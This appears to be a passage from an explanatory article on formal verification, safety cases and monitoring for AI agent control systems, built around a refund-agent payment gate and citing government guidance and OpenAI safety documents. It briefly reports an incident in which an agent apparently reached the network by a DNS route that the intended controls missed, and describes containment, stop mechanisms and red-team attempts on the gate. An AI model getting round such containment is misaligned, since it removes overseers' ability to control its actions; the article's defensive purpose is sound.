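These standards predate today's AI agents, and newer official guidance does not yet fill the gap. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, which the agencies call "super intelligence agents", though its advice may also suit companies that deploy them. The ten practices include installing technical controls, validating the monitors, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work after an incident.

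The ten practices are voluntary and do not include formal proof. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for testing AI models. NIST is also publishing a series of articles on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). **As of early December 2026, no official body appears to have set a level of formal proof for agent control systems.** A company has to choose its own level and be ready to defend it.

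### Safety cases

Companies in safety-critical industries often present such a defense as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). An AI company's safety framework is a policy for the whole organization, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a developer could use a safety case to explain how an individual system complies with it.

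A safety case for the refund agent could begin with the claim that the shop can safely let the agent propose refunds overnight with one supervisor on duty. That claim depends on several others, each with its own evidence:

- The design never pays after a stop order takes effect. The evidence is the machine-checked proof.
- The code follows the design. The evidence is the logs from the conformance tests.
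- The agent has no other route to the payment provider. The evidence is a review of its credentials and an attempt to get around the gate.
- The supervisor notices trouble and gives a stop order in time. The evidence is a series of drills.

The safety case must also include an argument for why the evidence supports each claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published outline for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no new risk of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The shop would make the same mistake if it put "TLC found no violation" under "the agent can't pay after a stop order". It would still need to argue that the code behaves like the model and that every payment goes through the gate.

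Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for AI tend to concentrate on tests just before deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. The refund gate's safety case should therefore include the counterexample to Design 1 and the reasons for choosing Design 2. The shop would have to keep the safety case up to date for as long as the gate runs.

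OpenAI is moving towards this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

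OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company handles a model during research, internal use, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think that training a model to behave as intended is enough yet to prevent harm. Much of the containment is conventional software, so model checking and proof could provide evidence about it. After release, OpenAI relies more on the language model's own behavior. A proof of the control system does not establish anything about that behavior.

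### Can formal work make a system less safe?

Formal work can do harm if a team cuts tests and monitoring to make room for it, or if managers treat a proof as sufficient assurance. People who work on safety cases call a similar failure "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. These risks are real because proofs omit so much. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were all outside the proved protocols. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study which found that incorrect handling of nonfatal errors triggered 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it examined. A simplified model could easily omit such errors.

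Some failures don't break any logical rule. Suppose the payment provider slows down for a minute, the gate's requests time out, and the gate sends them again. The extra requests can keep the provider slow long after the original problem has passed. `NeverLate` is true throughout, but hardly anyone gets a refund. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. In 2015, Amazon's engineers knew of no feasible way to predict them with a formal model. The company now simulates them, sometimes by adding probabilities to existing TLA+ or P models, although these techniques are still early.

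OpenAI's DNS incident shows why monitoring has to continue whatever the engineers have proved. A proof about the intended network controls would have assumed that no such DNS route existed. The monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. A stop mechanism that acts within 35 seconds shortens only the last part of such a delay, so a company should also practice deciding when to stop an agent.

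However, dropping formal methods wouldn't prevent false confidence, because tests can create it too. DynamoDB had passed extensive tests before TLC found a way for it to lose data. Formal specifications can also improve testing. Brooker and Desai report that deliberately causing faults and comparing the system's behavior with a formal specification catches many more bugs than looking for errors in logs and performance figures.

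The objection is therefore a good reason to postpone a proof if a team hasn't yet tested its code against its model, but a much weaker reason to skip the model check, which takes little effort and gives testers a list of dangerous sequences of events to try.

### What to sign before deployment

Before the refund gate goes live, a named person should sign a record that lets someone outside the team repeat every check. Outsiders cannot do this for OpenClaw, whose models are no longer public. The shop's record could look like this:

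| Item | Entry for the refund gate |
|---|---|
| Properties | `NeverLate` and the rule that the gate pays only approved requests, each as a formula and in plain words. The supervisor has read the plain version and accepts that a refund may still go out between a click on "stop" and the moment the order takes effect. |
| Bounds | TLC searched all 189 states with three requests. The proof extends `NeverLate` to any number of requests. The approval rule has only the bounded check. |
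| Assumptions | Every refund goes through the gate, only the clerk can approve, records survive a restart, and so on. Each assumption has a named owner and a date for its next review. |
| Tool versions | The exact versions of TLC, TLAPS and the provers that TLAPS used, with their settings. |
| Files others can run | The model, configuration files, proof, negative models and expected output, stored with the code. A colleague from another team has run them and obtained the same results. |
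| Evidence of conformance | The version of the code under test, and logs from its test runs, including runs that force a stop order between the check and the payment and runs in which the provider's reply is late, lost or repeated. |
| Changes that require a new check | Any change to the steps, to the code that reads or sets the stop flag, to the database's locking, to the payment provider, or to the tools and credentials the agent can use. A new refund ceiling requires only a solver query. A new language model doesn't require a new proof if its tools and permissions stay the same. |
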